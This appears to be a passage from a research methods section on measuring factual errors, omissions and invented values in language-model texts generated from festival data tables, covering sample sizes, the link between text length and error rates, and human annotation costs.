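| Kind | What to count | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Copied claims | Wrong values | All copied claims in the texts |
| Computed claims | Wrong counts, rankings and totals | All computed claims in the texts |
| Blank fields | Texts that give a value anyway | Texts about records with a blank field |
| Omissions | Missing values | All values that the texts should include |

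A single overall error rate could hide an important change. Examples that always end with a fee might help a model copy fees correctly but also make it invent fees for blank fields, and the two effects could cancel out. Separate rates each need enough cases. If only 5% of the 610 records have a blank fee, the rate for blank fields is based on about 30 texts per condition, which is too few to distinguish 27% from 44%. Leaving the fee blank in half of the test records would be better.

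Results should report omissions as well as errors, because a shorter text has fewer chances to be wrong. If 2% of claims are false, independently of each other, cutting a description from five claims to two lowers its chance of containing an error from 9.6% to 4.0%. If the in-context examples are short, the model will probably write shorter texts, and the share of texts with errors could fall by more than half without any claim becoming more reliable. The instruction should list the fields to cover, so that a missing one clearly counts as an omission.

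Counting errors per claim partly corrects for the length of the output, but the rate also falls when a model makes fewer difficult claims. When Onderková and colleagues let models choose what kind of statement to write, Gemma wrote simple ones most often and scored higher overall. Researchers should also count empty outputs instead of dropping them. Empty outputs made up 5% to 10% of the results from two reasoning models on the most varied set of tables.

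For fixed tables, code can check most of the claims, as in the test by Eida and colleagues. A language model could list each claim as a festival, a field and a value, and a program could compare the list with the table. People who don't know how many examples the prompt contained would still have to check whether the lists are complete. It would make sense to choose one main comparison in advance, for instance zero against four faithful examples, and have people read all 1,220 of those texts. At two minutes per text, that would take one person about 41 hours and cost about £370 at £9 an hour, roughly what Onderková and colleagues paid their annotators.
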